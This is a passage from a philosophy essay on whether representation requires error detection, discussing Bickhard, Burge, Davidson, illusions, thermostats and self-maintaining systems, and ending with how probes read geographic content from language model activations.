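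A robot with more hypotheses can narrow down the cause by acting again. Suppose that when D is high, there is a painting ahead 10 percent of the time, a person steps in the way 5 percent of the time and the sensor is stuck 1 percent of the time, and that these never coincide. After one failed drive, the probability of a painting is 10/16, or about 63 percent. The robot waits a minute and tries again. If people move away within that minute nine times in ten, a second failure raises the probability to 10/11.5, or 87 percent. The robot then drives through an opening it has used all day. If it succeeds, the sensor isn't stuck, and the probability of a painting rises to 10/10.5, or 95 percent.

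The machine with states A and B couldn't do this because it has no hypotheses about people or sensors. The salt network has a similar limitation, since all its error units inhibit the current concept. If it received its taste signals from someone with a heavy cold, it would drop "salt" even though the fault was in the tasting. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya suggest adding layers in which, for example, a unit for anchovies would send predictions to the salt unit. Such a layer could keep "salt" active when one taste signal is missing, although their simulation doesn't test this.

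Buckner relies on repetition instead. A system may revise the wrong thing after an error, but a bad revision tends to produce more errors, so it tends not to last. This works for faults that come and go, such as people in doorways. A permanently stuck sensor would push every revision in the wrong direction, and Buckner would have to exclude it as a failure of proper functioning.

### What connects the check to the world?

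All these designs compare one internal state with another. Suppose a careless engineer disconnects the bump sensor and connects PASSED to a timer, so that the robot enters PASSED after two seconds of driving, whatever the wheels do. The robot presses against the painted wall, enters PASSED and registers no error. On Bickhard's account, its anticipation has come true, because it anticipated only that driving would end in PASSED. The engineer would say the robot is wrong, because it has not passed through anything.

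Bickhard could accept that this robot has nothing to be wrong about, but then he has to explain why the properly wired robot does. Its anticipation is connected with openings because travelling two metres without a bump normally requires an opening. This is a correlation between PASSED and the world. Bickhard denies only that such correspondences amount to content, not that they exist or may matter to how a system works. But what a high D presupposes about the corridor depends on them, so covariation has a larger part in his theory than his criticisms of it suggest.

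Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, argues that theories like Bickhard's count too many things as representations, because a state can help to select actions without doing anything we would recognise as representing. He proposes a two-factor theory, in which a representation must both guide action and stand in a suitable relation to what it represents. The timer supports his proposal, because the faulty robot's D guides its actions just as the normal robot's does, and only D's relation to openings differs.

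Theorists of predictive processing also have to connect the check to the world. Kiefer and Hohwy say that a whole model represents the world by resembling its causal structure, that each part gets its content from its place in the model, and that the senses keep the model in line with the world. They admit that two very different causal structures could in principle produce the same sensory input, but think the chance of this in practice is negligible. Pain and Mann add Millikan's theory to this account. They hold that predictions represent states of affairs outside the system, and that prediction errors represent how far the predictions differ from those states. On their view, the function of the signals connects the check to the world.

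*Moderate Predictive Processing* argues that the constraints of predictive processing aren't strong enough to resolve disagreements about what its models represent. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, defend a modified, organism-centred fictionalism, on which representations are useful fictions in scientific explanation. This view doesn't need a single natural relation that fixes content, but it offers less to someone who wants the robot to have content regardless of how scientists find it useful to describe it.

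### From possible actions to doors and flies

The content Bickhard gives to the robot is about what the robot can do. Gładziejewski sums up such simple contents as "Circumstances affording action X, now". An archway, an open lift and a gap between two filing cabinets all let the robot through, so a high D is true of each of them. Likewise, the frog's opportunity to eat need not involve a fly in particular. But people can think about a door they don't want to go through, or a fly they would never eat.

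Bickhard proposes that representing an object, in its most primitive form, consists of having a stable, organised set of possible actions. A child can look at a toy block, turn it over, throw it or chew it, and each of these possibilities indicates that the others are available too. The set is stable because the child can recover all of it after many changes, such as walking away from the block or putting it in a box, though burning the block would destroy the set.

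A more capable robot might have such a set for a doorway. It could drive through, return from the other side, and push the door shut and open it again, and it would expect to be able to do the same the next day. A gap between two people in conversation would fail most of these tests. The tests would let the robot distinguish doorways from temporary gaps and give it several ways to discover a mistake.

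But the network's tests still limit the content of its representations. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya describe their salt unit as representing "a white salty substance", and a salt substitute that matched every stored pattern would never produce an error signal. The network would be making a mistake it can't detect if "salt" means the chemical compound, but no mistake if it means anything white and salty. On Buckner's theory, the unit could represent the compound if the network could learn new tests and its environment would lead it to do so.

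Bickhard's account of objects requires the same kind of variety in what a system can do. The frog in his example has only one use for a fly, so it may not meet that condition.

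## Is the error-detection condition too strong or too weak?

A robot can detect that some of its states are wrong by comparing what it expected with what happened. Vision scientists attribute representations to parts of the brain without first checking that those parts can detect their own errors. Either some of those attributions are mistaken or the error-detection condition is too strong.

Under the error-detection condition, R is a representation for a system S only if S can detect errors in R. *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in *Mind & Language*, argues that this condition is unmotivated. It also argues that the condition is too strong, because theories committed to it fail to capture representations proposed to explain visual illusions.

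Critics charge that the condition is unmotivated, and I think its supporters bear the burden of showing otherwise. Bickhard's argument from learning and Bielecka and Miłkowski's argument from causal relevance both show that error detection is useful, but neither shows that a state without it has no content. Some theorists may want the condition because it stops keys and simple receptors from counting as representations. But Gładziejewski's four conditions do that without making any one of them necessary, and *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (2023) takes the same approach to representations that resemble what they represent. Illusions can't refute a list of that kind, because they are counterexamples only to the claim that error detection is necessary.

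### The Müller-Lyer lines

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but one has fins that fold back over the line and the other has fins that splay outwards. The line with splayed fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both and found them equal.

In 1963 the psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that the visual system treats the fins as cues to depth. Splayed fins look like the far corner of a room, and arrowheads look like the near corner of a building. For small angles,

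estimated length ≈ estimated distance × visual angle.

At a reading distance of 50 centimetres, each line takes up an angle of 0.2 radians. Suppose the visual system puts the arrowhead line at 50 centimetres and the other at 55. It then makes the lines 10 and 11 centimetres long. Other researchers dispute Gregory's explanation, but it is a good example of a representation proposed to account for an illusion. The following argument uses it against the error-detection condition:

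1. The visual system contains a state that represents one line as farther away than it is.
2. The visual system cannot detect that this state is wrong.
3. If the error-detection condition is true, the state is therefore not a representation for the visual system.
4. So either the explanation is wrong to call the state a representation, or the condition is false.

Whether the visual system can detect the error depends on what we count as the system and which states we group together as R.

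If S is the whole person, she can detect that her impression of length is wrong. Once she has measured the lines, she will cut two shelves to the same length even if the lines still look unequal. But she learns nothing from the ruler about the distance estimate that, on Gregory's account, caused the impression. She sees a flat page and does not know that part of her brain has assigned two distances to it.

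In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the visual system itself has evidence that the page is flat, since the images in the two eyes show no difference in depth between the lines. Either the system doesn't compare this evidence with the depth it estimates from the fins, or the comparison doesn't affect its estimate of length. Kiefer and Hohwy propose an internal measure of misrepresentation, and by that measure there may be no error to detect. The measure is zero if the system's model makes a far corner the most probable cause of splayed fins and the estimate follows the model exactly.

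The visual system may still correct other mistakes about distance, for example when the person moves her head and near things shift more than far ones. If R covers every estimate of distance, the system can detect some errors in R, which is all Bickhard's condition requires. If R covers only the estimates that come from splayed fins on paper, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, the system may never detect an error in R. The illusion is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that a system must be able to detect every error. To refute the weaker claim that it must be able to detect some errors in each type of representation, a critic has to find a type of visual representation whose errors the system can never detect, and explain why states should be grouped into types that way.

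Bickhard would probably reject the argument at an earlier step, because he denies that the estimate of distance represents anything. On his theory, the estimate could at most help to set up an indication of what the person can do next, such as touch the end of the line by reaching a certain distance. Only that indication would have content, and the person can detect when she reaches and misses.

This reply saves the condition, but it changes how vision science explains illusions. Gregory says that one method of scaling gives the right length for a real corner and the wrong length for a drawing of one. Bickhard would have to say instead that the scaling leads to successful action in rooms and less successful action on paper. This kind of explanation is harder to give when the person does nothing. In the Kanizsa triangle, which Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *When We See But Don't See* (2013)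 uses as an illustration, people can see edges that are not physically there without reaching for anything.

The argument is a bigger problem for people who want to keep the representations that scientists already talk about. According to the abstract of *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, the causal relevance of content vindicates the notion of mental representation in scientific research. If Bielecka and Miłkowski required error detection of each mechanism, they might have to give up some of the representations they set out to vindicate.

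### Do illusions involve an error at all?

Someone might defend the condition by denying that the Müller-Lyer lines produce an error. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion*, argues that "illusion" has no coherent definition. He thinks most so-called illusions are either not illusions on any definition, consequences of how perceptual systems work, or products of artificial or impoverished displays. Zavagno (2023) also declines to treat illusions as errors. He holds that a person experiences an illusion when what they see conflicts with what they believe they should see, given what they know about the stimulus.

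Neither view removes the problem. A visual system can work as it always does and still produce an estimate of 11 centimetres for a 10-centimetre line. If the state is an estimate of length, measuring the line with a ruler shows that it is wrong. Zavagno's account explains why someone who has never measured the lines doesn't experience them as an illusion, but the estimate is the same before and after she measures them.

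Naive realists go further and hold that illusions never involve perceptual error, according to Byrne and Green's *Whither Naïve Realism?* (2025). Byrne and Green conclude that two leading attempts to explain away the apparent error fail, and they sketch a case for the rival view that perception represents. Even if naive realism were right, it would do little to help Bickhard or Bielecka and Miłkowski, because they need there to be misrepresentations for a system to detect.

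*The Radical Enactivist and Ecological Enterprise* (2025) reports that critics of representation rarely discuss illusions, partly because they think the notion already favours theories of representation. The paper questions whether it does. If the paper is right, the fact that two equal lines look unequal doesn't by itself show that the visual system contains a false representation, so the critic of the error-detection condition also needs a successful explanation that posits one.

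### Spiders, dogs and the concept of error

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argues that animals can have perceptual content even if they cannot think about their own perceptions. He rejects a long-standing philosophical view that a creature can represent an objective world only if it can also represent some of the conditions that make this possible, such as the difference between how things seem and how they are. Burge thinks its proponents confuse having a perception with understanding what perception is. In his account, a sensory state is a perceptual representation because of perceptual constancy, which Schulte also used to explain why perception is about distant things.

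Suppose a jumping spider looks at a beetle 1 centimetre wide, first from 10 centimetres away and then from 20. The visual angle falls from 0.1 to 0.05 radians. If the spider's visual system has size constancy, it combines angle with distance and estimates the width as 1 centimetre both times. Now suppose it places the beetle at 10 centimetres when the beetle is at 20. It estimates the width as half a centimetre, and the spider may attack an insect that is too big for it. The estimate is wrong before the spider jumps, and would be wrong even if the spider never jumped.

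Burge believes in such content because perceptual psychology explains animals' behavior by whether states like this one are accurate. None of these explanations requires the spider to find out that it was wrong. Someone might object that a surveyor's instrument also calculates size from angle and distance, so a supporter of Burge has to say what the spider has that the instrument lacks.

Donald Davidson's view is at the other extreme. "Rational Animals" (1982) discusses a dog that chases a cat, which runs up a maple while the dog barks at the foot of an oak. Davidson denies that the dog believes the cat is in the oak, though we would naturally say it does. He holds that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and so understands that a belief can be false. He thinks this understanding requires communication in language. His test is surprise. A man who believes he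 has a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he recognises that his belief was false. A dog that found no cat in the oak might just look somewhere else, without recognising any mistake.

Burge's criticism applies directly to any attempt to extend Davidson's requirement from belief to perception. It applies less directly to Bickhard, who requires no concept of error. Bickhard also describes more reflective systems, in which a second level interacts with the first and represents facts about it, such as that a routine has run three times. The second level might be able to represent a failed anticipation as a failure, which would be closer to what Davidson requires. But Bickhard doesn't think a system needs a second level in order to represent.

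Bickhard's condition may be too strong for simple animals. Bielecka and Miłkowski observe that frogs may be unable to detect failure, at least with the things they snap at. If so, then by Bickhard's own standard a frog doesn't represent the opportunity to eat, although he uses it as an example of an animal that does. He could reply that this is a question for biologists, and that we should leave the case open until they answer it. On Burge's view, the frog's visual content doesn't depend on whether it can detect failure.

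### How far can the condition be relaxed?

Supporters of the condition can loosen it to answer the objections from both illusions and simple animals. One way is to let another part of the system detect the error. The 2020 chapter on error detection allows this, because it lets representational mechanisms "contain (or interact with)" mechanisms that detect errors. The person with the ruler then meets the condition, because measuring changes how she uses what she sees, though not what she sees.

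Error detection works only if the detector is partly independent of the state it checks. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models. If a model's confidence comes from the signal that produced its answer, it will always be most confident in the answer it gave. The brain may have independent estimates of size. In *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams*, Henke (2024) discusses experiments in which illusions seem to affect action less than perception. If they do, the processes that guide the hand might have a more accurate estimate of an object's size than perception does. Critics have disputed both the experiments and the conclusion that perception and action use separate streams of processing. Even if the brain has two estimates, it can use them to detect an error only if some process compares them.

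Allowing other parts to help also makes it harder to say what the system is. The delivery robot's engineer interacts with the robot, and she can detect every false doorway by checking her floor plan. If the robot and the engineer together form a system, the robot's D passes the test. Bickhard wants representation for the robot itself, so he has to exclude her. To do that, he needs a principle for drawing the system's boundary, and the error-detection requirement doesn't supply one.

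Another way to relax the condition is to require only that detection be possible. Bickhard already says that error must be "at least potentially detectable". A person who has never measured the Müller-Lyer lines could do so with the eyes, hands and brain she has now. How the relaxed condition applies to errors that are always the same is less clear. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, asks us to take seriously the possibility that nothing has the colours that our experiences represent. Every colour experience would then be wrong in the same way, so none would conflict with the rest. Humans might discover the error through physics, but a bee could not. If a human's colour experience had content for that reason and a bee's did not, content would depend on abilities that have little to do with seeing. Mendelovici directs her argument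 at theories such as Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's, so the critics of error detection also need to explain reliable error.

A system may also detect an error that it cannot correct. In *More about Error*, a chapter of his 1996 book, Cummins calls an error forced if a system's scheme of representation makes it unavoidable. The Fahrenheit scale, for example, cannot represent ratios of temperature. Suppose a controller treats 80 degrees Fahrenheit as twice as hot as 40, and predicts that the pressure in a sealed tank will double. The absolute temperature and the pressure each rise by only about 8 percent. The controller can register that its prediction failed, even if its scheme cannot represent the correct ratio. By contrast, the visual system can represent two lines as equal, so its error about the Müller-Lyer lines isn't forced, but it doesn't detect the error.

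Requiring only that a system could detect its errors weakens the arguments for the condition. A system can't learn from an error that it could have registered but never did. Bielecka and Miłkowski's argument is weaker too, because they want the truth or falsity of a state to affect what happens next in the system, and a check that never runs has no effect.

Supporters can also say that detection may come later. This seems right for people, who often discover in the evening that they were wrong in the morning. The system must keep some record of its earlier state, or a later surprise will not count against that state. But when it acts, a system that will later discover its mistake is no better informed than one that never will. Bickhard objects to Millikan that a frog cannot compare its signal with what is in front of it when it snaps. But his own robots cannot make that comparison either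 when they set off towards a painted doorway, if they detect the error only later. His complaint then has to be that the frog never finds out, which is a claim about how frogs learn, not about whether evolutionary history can determine content.

### Thermostats and checksums

Relaxing the condition allows more machines to meet it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees reads 17, registers a difference of 3 and starts the boiler. Many people call this difference an error signal. Bickhard includes servomechanisms, which reduce such differences, among the systems that error can guide.

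But the difference is not an error in anything the thermostat represents. The setting works like an instruction to make the room 20 degrees, and the reading of 17 may be accurate. Now suppose the sun falls on the sensor, so that it reads 25 although the room is at 17. If the reading has content, it is now false, but the thermostat registers only that 25 is more than 20 and leaves the boiler off. It can compare its reading with its setting, but it cannot check whether the reading is correct.

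Adding a few parts to the thermostat changes the verdict. Suppose it has a state, WARMER, which it enters if its reading rises by at least half a degree within twenty minutes of starting the boiler. If it doesn't enter WARMER, it stops the boiler and turns on an electric heater. Running the boiler now presupposes that the boiler has fuel and that nobody has left a window open. The thermostat can register that at least one such presupposition was false, and it uses the result to select its next action. This is very close to Bickhard's description of the simplest representing system. He can either accept that the thermostat has a minimal representation or look for something else that it lacks.

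A checksum is a number that a computer sends with a message so that the receiver can check whether the message changed in transit. In a simple version, the sender adds up the bytes and keeps the remainder after division by 256. For the bytes 12, 200 and 77, the sum is 289, so the checksum is 33. If the last byte arrives as 78, the receiver calculates 34 and rejects the message. If the bytes arrive as 13, 199 and 77, the two changes cancel out and the receiver accepts the message.

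The receiver can detect whether a reading changed in transmission, but not whether it matches the temperature of the room. Suppose the sunlit sensor sends the false reading 25. If the reading arrives unchanged, the checksum matches and the receiver accepts it. If a fault on the line happens to change it to 17, the correct temperature, the checksum fails and the receiver rejects it.

Someone could say that the received message represents the sent message, and that the checksum detects misrepresentation. If so, every hard disk has representations for itself, which is surely not what Bickhard meant. He can answer that the receiver needs to anticipate how some interaction will go. That seems the right answer for him, but it means that anticipation distinguishes the robot from the hard disk, since both detect mismatches.

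This refutes the view that a mismatch signal is enough for representation. Error detection could still be necessary, because something can meet one necessary condition and fail another.

### False readings and broken sensors

The thermostat also shows how a representational error differs from a malfunction. When the sun falls on the sensor, the reading is false but no part is broken, because the sensor correctly measures its own temperature, which isn't the room's. If the sensor is stuck at 17 and the room happens to be at 17, the sensor has malfunctioned but its reading is true. A theory is therefore wrong if it treats every false state as a breakdown or every breakdown as a false state.

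A machine may be able to detect a faulty sensor but not a false reading. Engineers could program the thermostat to report a fault if its reading hasn't changed at all for six hours, because a working sensor's reading always varies slightly. This check would expose a stuck sensor even while its reading was true, but it wouldn't detect a false reading of 25 caused by sunlight on a working sensor. To detect that error, the thermostat needs other evidence about the room's temperature, perhaps from a second sensor in the shade.

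Bickhard classes representational error as one kind of functional error, in which an indication of what the system could do next turns out to be wrong. Bielecka and Miłkowski require a mechanism that responds to the accuracy of its own states, and the second sensor would meet that requirement, at least in part. But as with the steam engine's two speed indicators, something other than the comparison has to make both readings about the same thing.

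### Does detection presuppose content?

Explaining content by error detection may be circular. To detect that a state is wrong, a system seems to need both the state's content and some representation of how things really are. But on this theory, the state has content only because the system can detect its errors. There may also be a regress. If the system has to represent the error as an error, that representation needs content too, so the system must be able to detect errors in it, which would require a further representation.

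Bickhard answers the regress objection with the delivery robot's pointers, which pick out an internal state without representing it. After twenty minutes, the improved thermostat is either in WARMER or not, and either can affect what it does next. There is no regress because the thermostat doesn't have to represent the failure.

This answers the objection as far as the mechanism goes. We can describe every step without using the word "means", and engineers could build it. But the mechanism doesn't explain why failing to enter WARMER counts as an error. A game program might roll a simulated die and follow a pointer to one state if it shows a six, and take another branch if it doesn't. Nobody thinks the program has made a mistake when it rolls a four, because it wasn't supposed to roll a six. The thermostat's designers would say that it was supposed to enter WARMER. Bickhard can't rely on the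 designers, since the content would then be borrowed from them, and he has ruled out evolutionary history as a source of functions. He relies instead on what a process currently contributes to keeping its system in existence. If the boiler fails to start, the pipes and the people in the house may freeze, but the thermostat will keep working as long as it has power.

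## Does a machine need something at stake for its errors to count?

An error signal doesn't show why a mismatch is a failure, and Bickhard can't appeal to what a machine's designers intended. In *Inter- and En- activism* (2016), he looks for an answer in thermodynamics. Success is better than failure, and few distinctions in physics have an asymmetry that could explain why. He thinks the distinction between things that last if left alone and things that must be kept going has such an asymmetry.

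### Rocks, flames and bacteria

A candle flame in a sealed jar soon goes out, while a rock can sit in a sealed box for a million years. The flame is a process far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which means it exists only while energy and matter flow through it.

Some processes of this kind, such as the reactions in a vat that pumps keep supplied with chemicals, depend entirely on outside help. The flame helps to keep itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns, and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. Bickhard calls such a process self-maintaining. But a flame can't do anything different when the wax runs low.

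Bickhard takes his next example from Donald Campbell. A bacterium keeps swimming while it is heading towards more sugar. If it is heading towards less, it tumbles and swims again until it happens to head towards more. Swimming helps keep it alive only when it is heading towards more sugar. The bacterium can detect the difference and switch between swimming and tumbling, so it goes on maintaining itself as its situation changes. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance and treats it as a simple form of autonomy, which comes in degrees.

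In his account, anything that helps such a process persist serves a function for it. Melting wax serves a function for the flame, and tumbling serves one for a bacterium heading the wrong way.

### Serving a function and having one

Historical theories first explain what it is for an organ to have a function, and then say that the organ serves that function when it performs it. Bickhard starts with what it is to serve a function and uses that to explain what it is to have one. On his account, an organ can serve a function before anything has that function, so the heart of a lion with no ancestors serves one from its first beat.

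Bickhard then has to explain malfunction, because a heart that has stopped contributes nothing. He answers that other parts of the body depend on it. Blood can't deliver oxygen unless it circulates, and it can't circulate unless something in the heart's position pumps it. The rest of the body therefore "presupposes" pumping, meaning that it can't work without it. On his account, having a function means being presupposed in this way. A failing heart still has the function of pumping because the rest of the body still needs it to pump.

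An activity can also presuppose something about the outside world. Swimming up the gradient presupposes food at the top, because it feeds the bacterium only if food is there. If a chemist adds a substance that triggers the bacterium's sugar sensor but has no food value, the presupposition is false, and the bacterium swims towards the substance and starves.

The bacterium doesn't detect this failure, because its sensor keeps responding and it never tumbles. In *Normativity*, Allen and Bickhard (2011) describe the bacterium's activities only as appropriate or inappropriate. They reserve success and failure for animals like the frog, which selects from several possible actions. The action either turns out as indicated or doesn't, and the frog can use the result as feedback.

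Having something at stake is therefore different from being able to detect errors. The starving bacterium has something at stake but can't detect its error, while the delivery robot with PASSED can detect its error but seems to have nothing at stake. On Bickhard's account, a frog has both. Each flick of its tongue presupposes that there is something to catch. When the frog flicks at a shadow, it doesn't end up in the state that a successful flick would lead to. That mismatch is a failure for the frog because eating helps keep it alive.

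### What Bickhard asks of a machine

Bickhard's earlier accounts required less. In 1973 he described a system and its environment as two abstract machines, each receiving the other's outputs as its inputs, with no requirement for a body or a supply of energy. In his early paper on the machine with final states A and B, he required only that the machine have goals, so that failing to reach one would count against its anticipation. He called the organisation this machine needs "in-principle easy to design and to build", though he expected interesting examples to be complex.

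In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard held that moderately complex robots already had representations for themselves. A robot qualifies if its actions affect its later inputs and it indicates internal states that may not occur. The delivery robot with PASSED meets both requirements.

By 2009 he was explaining failure in terms of self-maintenance. It is hard to say when he changed his mind, because he traces his account of norms in far-from-equilibrium systems back to 1993, several years before the robot paper. He may have held both ideas for a while without applying the stricter one to robots.

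Bickhard had a good reason to want more than goals. In 2009 he criticized Cummins's version of the toy car that steers by a groove. If the car's goal is to get through a maze, the groove may fit the maze perfectly. If the goal is to hit the wall at a certain point, the same groove is wrong, and Cummins doesn't explain what makes either one the car's goal. Bickhard's early machine has the same problem, since its designer decided what would count as reaching goal G202. Defining a machine's goal as whatever state it keeps moving towards doesn't solve the problem, because a river would then have the goal of reaching the sea, and a river doesn't fail when someone dams it.

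In an interview with Faggella (2015), Mark Bickhard says, "I don't think computers could ever have normativity." He says robots as we now conceive them aren't far-from-equilibrium systems, and compares their parts to rocks. But he also says that engineers might one day build far-from-equilibrium systems, and that future robots "might have a stake in the world". So he rules out computers and robots of the present kind, but not every artificial system.

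To qualify, an artificial system would have to depend on its own activity to continue existing. Bickhard also thinks such robots are too complicated to design from scratch and would have to learn their way around the world as infants do. He suggests that a robot might begin to have a stake by maintaining what it has learned and what it has become through learning.

Susser (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Body*, uses these ideas to advise engineers to start with simple physical systems that have to cope with their surroundings to keep functioning. He thinks attaching a humanoid body to a complex computer is a mistake, because the body should be what gives the system a need for intelligence. He expects that people would find it hard to tell a truly intelligent artificial system from a living one.

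The philosopher Johannes Jaeger takes a harder line than Bickhard. The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care that brains and AI are not the same* introduces a July 2026 podcast interview with him. According to its summary, living beings must continuously regenerate themselves, which AI does not and cannot do.

### A robot that charges itself

Suppose the delivery robot looks for its charging dock when its battery falls below 20 percent, and delivers parcels the rest of the time. Like the bacterium, it detects a change in its situation and selects the activity that keeps it running. If D wrongly indicates a doorway on the way to the dock, the robot's battery may run out in the corridor. But according to an undated Emerj account of an interview with Bickhard, almost every part of a robot that plugs itself in is still at thermodynamic equilibrium, like the rock.

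But most of a candle is like the rock too. The wax and wick would last for years in a drawer, and only the flame needs maintaining. The robot's equivalent of the flame is its running program, which stops when the power runs out.

Bickhard could answer that the robot loses very little by stopping. If someone charges it a month later, it starts again with the same program and everything it has learned, whereas a mouse can't be revived a month after it stops breathing. This difference is real, but it doesn't clearly separate machines from living things, because some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no activity and then start growing again. Since Bickhard thinks autonomy comes in degrees, he should probably allow that the self-charging robot has a little.

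Emerj's account also mentions machine memories that are far from equilibrium. The main memory of an ordinary computer stores data as electric charges, which leak away in a fraction of a second unless a circuit renews them. The stored data usually do nothing to keep that circuit going, so the memory, like the vat with its pumps, relies on something else for all its maintenance.

### Can training supply the goal?

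Function theorists such as Dretske and Shea don't require a stake of this kind, because on their theories learning from feedback can give an internal state its function. If trial and error shaped the robot, a collision with the painted wall is a failure, even if collisions can't harm the robot.

Bickhard can ask who decided that getting through a doorway was a success. The engineer did, by arranging for a bump to weaken the link from D to the motors and a clear run to strengthen it. If she had done the reverse, the robot would have learned to hit walls, and a collision would have been a success. A function theorist can accept this. The engineer's choice explains why the robot was trained one way rather than the other, but the training determines which outcome preserved the link. Similarly, a breeder may choose which dogs to mate, but the dogs' abilities don't belong to the breeder.

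Bickhard also has to explain why self-maintenance is a better source of norms than training. He says in a note that stability is not normative in itself, and that contributions to stability are functional relative to stability. The robot's bump sensor is likewise functional relative to getting through doorways. He can reply that nobody has to choose persistence as the flame's goal, because the flame either keeps going or ceases to exist, whatever an observer thinks. But certain outcomes strengthened the robot's connections, and that is also true whatever an observer thinks.

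Allen and Bickhard say that a self-maintaining system "has a normative stake in its own existence", and they count a candle flame as one. Most people would say that nothing goes badly for a flame when someone blows it out. If "stake" means only that the flame needs certain conditions to keep burning, it is unclear why that need makes failure possible when training does not. If it means something more, Bickhard has to explain what that is and why a flame has it.

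### Harmful truths and useful falsehoods

Any theory that defines truth by survival has a problem, because a true belief can harm the person who holds it and a false one can help. The notes to Brain Inspired's podcast interview *BI 109 Mark Bickhard* (2021) seem to attribute such a theory to Bickhard. They describe an anticipation as true if enacting it helps the organism maintain its thermodynamic relation with the world, and false if it doesn't.

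Suppose a walker wrongly believes there is a bear on the path ahead. He turns back, and so avoids a rockfall. Another walker correctly believes that a bridge will hold her weight. She crosses it, and falling rocks hit her on the other side. By the standard in the notes, his belief was true and hers was false.

The best policy can even be one that produces mostly false alarms. Suppose running to its burrow uses 1 unit of a mouse's energy, being caught by a hawk is as bad as losing 100 units, and running always works. The mouse does better to run whenever the probability of a hawk is above 1 percent. It should therefore run at shadows that have a 2 percent chance of being a hawk, even though an average of 98 in every 100 of those runs will be false alarms.

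Allen and Bickhard's paper gives a better account of truth than the podcast notes. They distinguish whether an action is appropriate, whether it succeeds, and whether the assumption behind it is true of the environment. The woman on the bridge anticipates that walking forward will take her to the other side. It does, so her anticipation was true despite the rocks. Bickhard could say that the mouse's state indicates that running will lead to the burrow, rather than meaning "hawk", and that this indication is usually true. The man's belief about the bear would involve anticipations of what he would meet if he went on, which are false even though he never tests them.

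Bickhard uses both standards in the 2009 paper. He calls an activity "false, or unfaithful" to its nature if it fails to contribute to the system's autonomy, and he calls an anticipation false if the interaction doesn't proceed as anticipated. The two standards can conflict, as in the bridge example, where only the one based on anticipation gives the right answer. If he relies on that one, persistence explains why the system's anticipations can succeed or fail at all, but it doesn't determine whether a particular representation is true.

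Even this smaller role for persistence is hard to defend in some cases. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. If it stings a thick leather glove instead of a hand, its attack fails, but a successful attack would not have helped the bee survive either. Function theorists can say that stinging evolved because it protected colonies. Bickhard could treat the colony as the system that maintains itself, but then the failure would be the colony's, and he wants to attribute representation to the individual animal.

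Bickhard himself mentions another difficulty in a note to the 2009 paper, where he says that accidental contributions to stability pose an "interesting challenge" to his account of function. He doesn't answer it there, but refers to a book in preparation, probably *The Whole Person*, which Lehigh University has since described as his latest book.

If a metal splinter enters a soldier's artery and happens to plug the hole it made, it keeps him alive, so on Bickhard's account it serves a function. Bickhard might say that the splinter serves a function without having one. But the soldier's blood can't keep circulating unless something in that position plugs the hole, and the same kind of dependence gives the heart its function. Bickhard could accept that the splinter has a function as long as the body depends on it. Historical theories avoid this result because no process of selection or learning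 put the splinter there to stop bleeding.

### A habit that keeps itself going

Like Bickhard, enactivists connect cognition with the way living things maintain themselves. But he disagrees with their central idea of autopoiesis, that a living system continuously produces its own parts and boundary. He thinks it leads them to focus too much on what happens inside the system and too little on how the system interacts with its environment. Many enactivists also reject internal representation. Bickhard replies that the activities they describe depend on what people have learned, and that this dependence can lead to error.

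*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) considers two enactivist conditions for an artificial agent. The agent must produce and maintain itself as a distinct physical individual, and it must adapt its behavior to stay viable. Engineers would find the first condition hard to meet. In *Robotics, biological grounding and the Fregean tradition*, Hooijmans uses the term "biological grounding problem" for the task of deciding what a robot must copy from living things. Once someone raises this question, it can seem that a robot would have to copy every biological feature.

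Ezequiel Di Paolo has suggested a self-sustaining pattern of behavior, such as a habit, as an easier target. The delivery robot could have one. Suppose the link from D to its motors loses 10 percent of its strength every night and gains 0.09 on any day when the robot gets through a doorway. The robot acts on D only while the strength is above 0.5. If it succeeds every day, the strength settles at 0.9. If it then meets only painted doorways, the strength falls to 0.53 after five nights and 0.48 after six, and the robot stops acting on D.

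Acting on D produces the successes that keep the link strong, much as burning produces the heat that keeps the wax melting. A run of false doorways would end the habit without harming the robot. A strict reading of the 2009 account requires the robot's own existence to be at stake, so the risk to the habit would not be enough. But Bickhard's suggestion that a robot could gain a stake by maintaining what it has learned seems to fit this case.

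## Do language models have representations if correlation or function is enough?

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To do this, it turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes the list layer by layer. The model has no corridor to cross or battery to run down, but covariation and function theories don't require a system to have anything at stake or to notice its own mistakes. If one of these theories is right, some of the activations may already have content.

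Researchers look for that content with probes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a study in which Gurnee and Tegmark gave place names to Llama-2, a family of models that Meta had trained on text, and tried to read each place's position from the activations. For longitude, a probe of this kind is the formula

estimated longitude = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The term w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The researchers fit w and b to places whose longitude they know, and then test the formula on other places. The weights pick out a direction among the activations, and L will stand here for the reading along that direction. In Llama-2, the readings for the test places closely matched real geography.

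Testing the formula on new places matters because a layer with 8,000 units gives it 8,000 weights to adjust, enough to fit almost any list of longitudes for 1,000 cities, even a random one. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and target properties grows with the size of the model. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, many of the similarities between models that had supported the Platonic Representation Hypothesis disappeared.

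A probe that passes the test shows that L covaries with longitude, but the model might not use L. Researchers can check by adding (Δ/|w|²)w to the activations, where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. This raises the reading by exactly Δ degrees whether or not the model uses L, so the evidence comes from the model's later behavior. If it starts answering questions about Denver as though the city were further east, it uses L.

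### A network that learned Othello

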